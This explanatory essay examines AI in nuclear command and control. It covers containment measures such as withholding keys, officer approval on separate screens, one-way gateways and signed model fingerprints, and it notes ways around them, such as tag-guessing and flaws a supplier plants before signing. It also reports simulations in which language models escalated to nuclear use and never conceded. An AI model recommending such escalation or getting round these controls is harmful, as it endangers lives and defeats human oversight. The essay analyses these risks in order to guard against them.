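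Designers have no good reason to let a model decide whether an order is genuine, because a short program can check an authentication tag exactly. Even using a model to repair messages damaged by radio noise would weaken the check if each possible repair were submitted to it. A 1,220-bit message with one wrong bit has 1,220 possible repairs. Trying them all would give a forger up to 1,220 chances from one transmission, raising the probability of passing a 20-bit check from about 1 in a million to as much as 1 in 860. An ordinary program that made the same repairs would weaken the check equally, so designers would need a longer tag in either case.

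### Keeping a model away from the keys

The US government hasn't published a design for confining models in its nuclear systems, but engineers could use existing mechanisms. The simplest is to give the model no keys. A language model can write a message that looks exactly like a launch order, but without the key it has only about a one in a million chance of guessing a 20-bit tag on one try. The checking equipment must also limit the number of attempts, since a program connected directly to it could try every tag in about 17 minutes at a thousand a second.

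A model can issue valid orders without holding the key if it can get other equipment to use the key. For example, it could do so if it drafted orders and software at headquarters automatically added an authentication tag to every draft. An officer therefore has to approve each message on a device whose screen the model doesn't control. Otherwise the officer might read "plan 4" on the screen and approve it while the device receives plan 7 and computes a valid tag for that.

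One-way gateways add a second barrier. Warning data could pass through one gateway to the model, and the model's results through another to a display, with neither gateway connected to the order path. An officer who wanted to use a suggested plan would type its number into a separate terminal. A two-digit number has only 100 possible values, so it holds less than seven bits, far too little to carry malicious software.

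DIU's project is less restrictive. DIU wants displays for people, but also connections that pass results straight to automated command systems. That may make sense for missile defence, where there is very little time to react, but the same connection in a nuclear order path would remove the barrier.

Digital signatures can show which model ran and on what data. After testing a model, an evaluator computes a short fingerprint of its file and signs it. The computer recomputes the fingerprint before loading the model and does not run it if even one of its internal numbers has changed. If the sensors sign their data and the computer keeps a protected log, investigators can later run the same model on the same inputs. The log must also include any random numbers the model used, because many language models give different answers to the same question.

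If a dishonest supplier planted a flaw before the evaluator signed the file, however, the flawed model would have a valid signature.

### When people trust bad advice

In 2026 American forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source told CNN that the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately comment.

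If the account is accurate, keys and gateways would have made no difference, because the analyst was real and so were the orders the forces were preparing to follow. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) calls this a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since CNN didn't establish how the analyst used the chatbot. Officials discovered the mistake in time, though aircraft were already in the air, but after a warning of missile attack they might have only minutes to find such an error.

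Bad data can cause the same problem as a bad model. On 28 February 2026, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in the Maven system, whose exact role is still in dispute. A system that checks only signatures will accept old data if it was validly signed. Checking the date as well can prevent this, but even recent data can be wrong.

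*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries accept automated advice. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew the least about AI trusted the algorithm slightly too little, while those who knew a little relied on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among those who knew the most. A brief introduction to AI might therefore make officers trust it too much.

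Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, which is encouraging. But fewer than half of those invited took part, and a 12-minute survey taken for a small course bonus is little like a nuclear crisis. The researchers also can't show that training caused the difference.

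A more accurate model can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a model gives bad advice once in 100 cases, and an officer fails to catch one bad recommendation in ten. The officer then follows bad advice once in 1,000 cases. If engineers reduce the model's error rate to one in 1,000 but the officer stops checking, the officer still follows bad advice once in 1,000 cases.

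Ignoring a machine can also be deadly. When the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that result, according to Kahn and colleagues. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of leaving the systems on automatic settings. Telling officers to trust the machine less would not have prevented both kinds of error.

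### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have studied how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, five models each ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, though violent and nuclear actions were rare.

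Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public statement and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level:

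| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the accident rule, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in its one case. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only reason for the difference. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

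*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single questions instead of long games. The questions used 151 scenarios written by experts, with different countries in the decision-maker's role, and produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

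The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of crisis answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2 percent or more of its answers. Threats and use together averaged 31 percent of answers when the models advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. This difference isn't necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear policies.

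The models' answers were often inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, with quite different results. Games in Payne's simulation lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2 percent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games, but GPT-5.2 did so in 64 percent of its games. Game length therefore doesn't explain the whole difference, and some of it probably comes from the scenarios and from playing to win against an opponent. A military that tested a model only with single questions could badly misjudge how it would behave in a long crisis.

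Neither study shows that a model would push a real president towards war. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, though they cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies. The results are a good reason not to let a language model recommend nuclear options, but they are weak evidence about a model that only searches infrared images for missiles.

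### What the rules cover

The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 goes into more detail. It states that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and it names three of them:

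- the functioning of weapon systems
- the validation of communications from command authorities
- the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human actions

This is a statement of policy, and the word "should" makes it weaker than a ban. The Congressional Research Service's summary gives no test for when AI compromises a safeguard. The named safeguards also don't include warning assessment, so a model could influence whether a president believes an attack is under way without directly affecting any of them.

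In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp had argued for such a commitment and call it a "valuable first step", but they describe the wider progress since their 2024 article as modest. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear states had made some form of this promise by August 2026, all except Israel and North Korea. In November 2026, Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* still called for agreements that turn the principle into "operational safeguards".

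By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a broader political declaration on military AI. To reduce over-reliance, it urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits.

Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a state was keeping its promise. Fujimoto and Benz compare this problem with one under a 1987 treaty, which banned one type of missile but not another that looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable measurement exists for AI. A signed fingerprint could show that a computer had loaded an approved model, but it couldn't rule out a different model running on another computer.

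### How much AI to allow

Strategic Command's case for AI is strongest when officers have more data than they can read in a few minutes. During the false alarm of 3 June 1980, a program that put the sensor reports next to the alarm might have ended the confusion sooner. But a faster summary helps only if leaders use the time it saves to check the warning rather than to decide sooner.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that keeping a human in the loop isn't enough. It is unclear how much control leaders have if they depend on AI assessments, or if AI leaves them so little time that they can't keep up without it. The organization wants every nuclear state to carry out new fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. Earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can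 test them adequately, and neither assumption is safe for AI.

A review would be especially useful for finding models that entered through shared networks or suppliers. It could also test officers together with the software, by giving the officers a wrong recommendation during an exercise and recording how many notice. But a review every few years would miss changes to models that developers update every few months, so each important update would need its own tests.

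Leveson would exclude AI altogether. She is right about checking and releasing orders, where ordinary programs and people can do the job. Her argument is weaker for warning systems, since the software that raised the 1983 false alarm had no proof of correctness either. A model could be useful there if it makes different mistakes from the existing software and officers can still see the original sensor data. But it would add complexity to a system that Leveson wants to simplify, and a government that can wait for confirmation of an attack needs it less.

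### Automated threats

A few strategists want more automation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) notes that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American version of the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to deter attacks on Washington. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to make sure it could retaliate if its leaders were killed. If the system detected a nuclear attack and couldn't reach the leadership, it would automatically pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer, who would still have to act. Britain's letters of last resort serve much the same purpose without automation.

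Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state could also automate nuclear launch to make its threats more believable. Suppose Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. NATO might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. If a computer would launch the weapons automatically, Russia's leaders could claim that the decision was out of their hands.

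They tested this scenario on the British public and members of Parliament, and report that automation made the threats more credible and people more willing to back down. But in the study itself, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), automated threats were significantly more effective on members of Parliament than other explicit threats, but not significantly more credible. Credibility was about 39 percent for both. The study therefore describes the incentive to automate as somewhat limited. A government that automated its threats would also have to trust its software to recognize when NATO had intervened, and if nobody could stop the launch, nobody could correct a false alarm.
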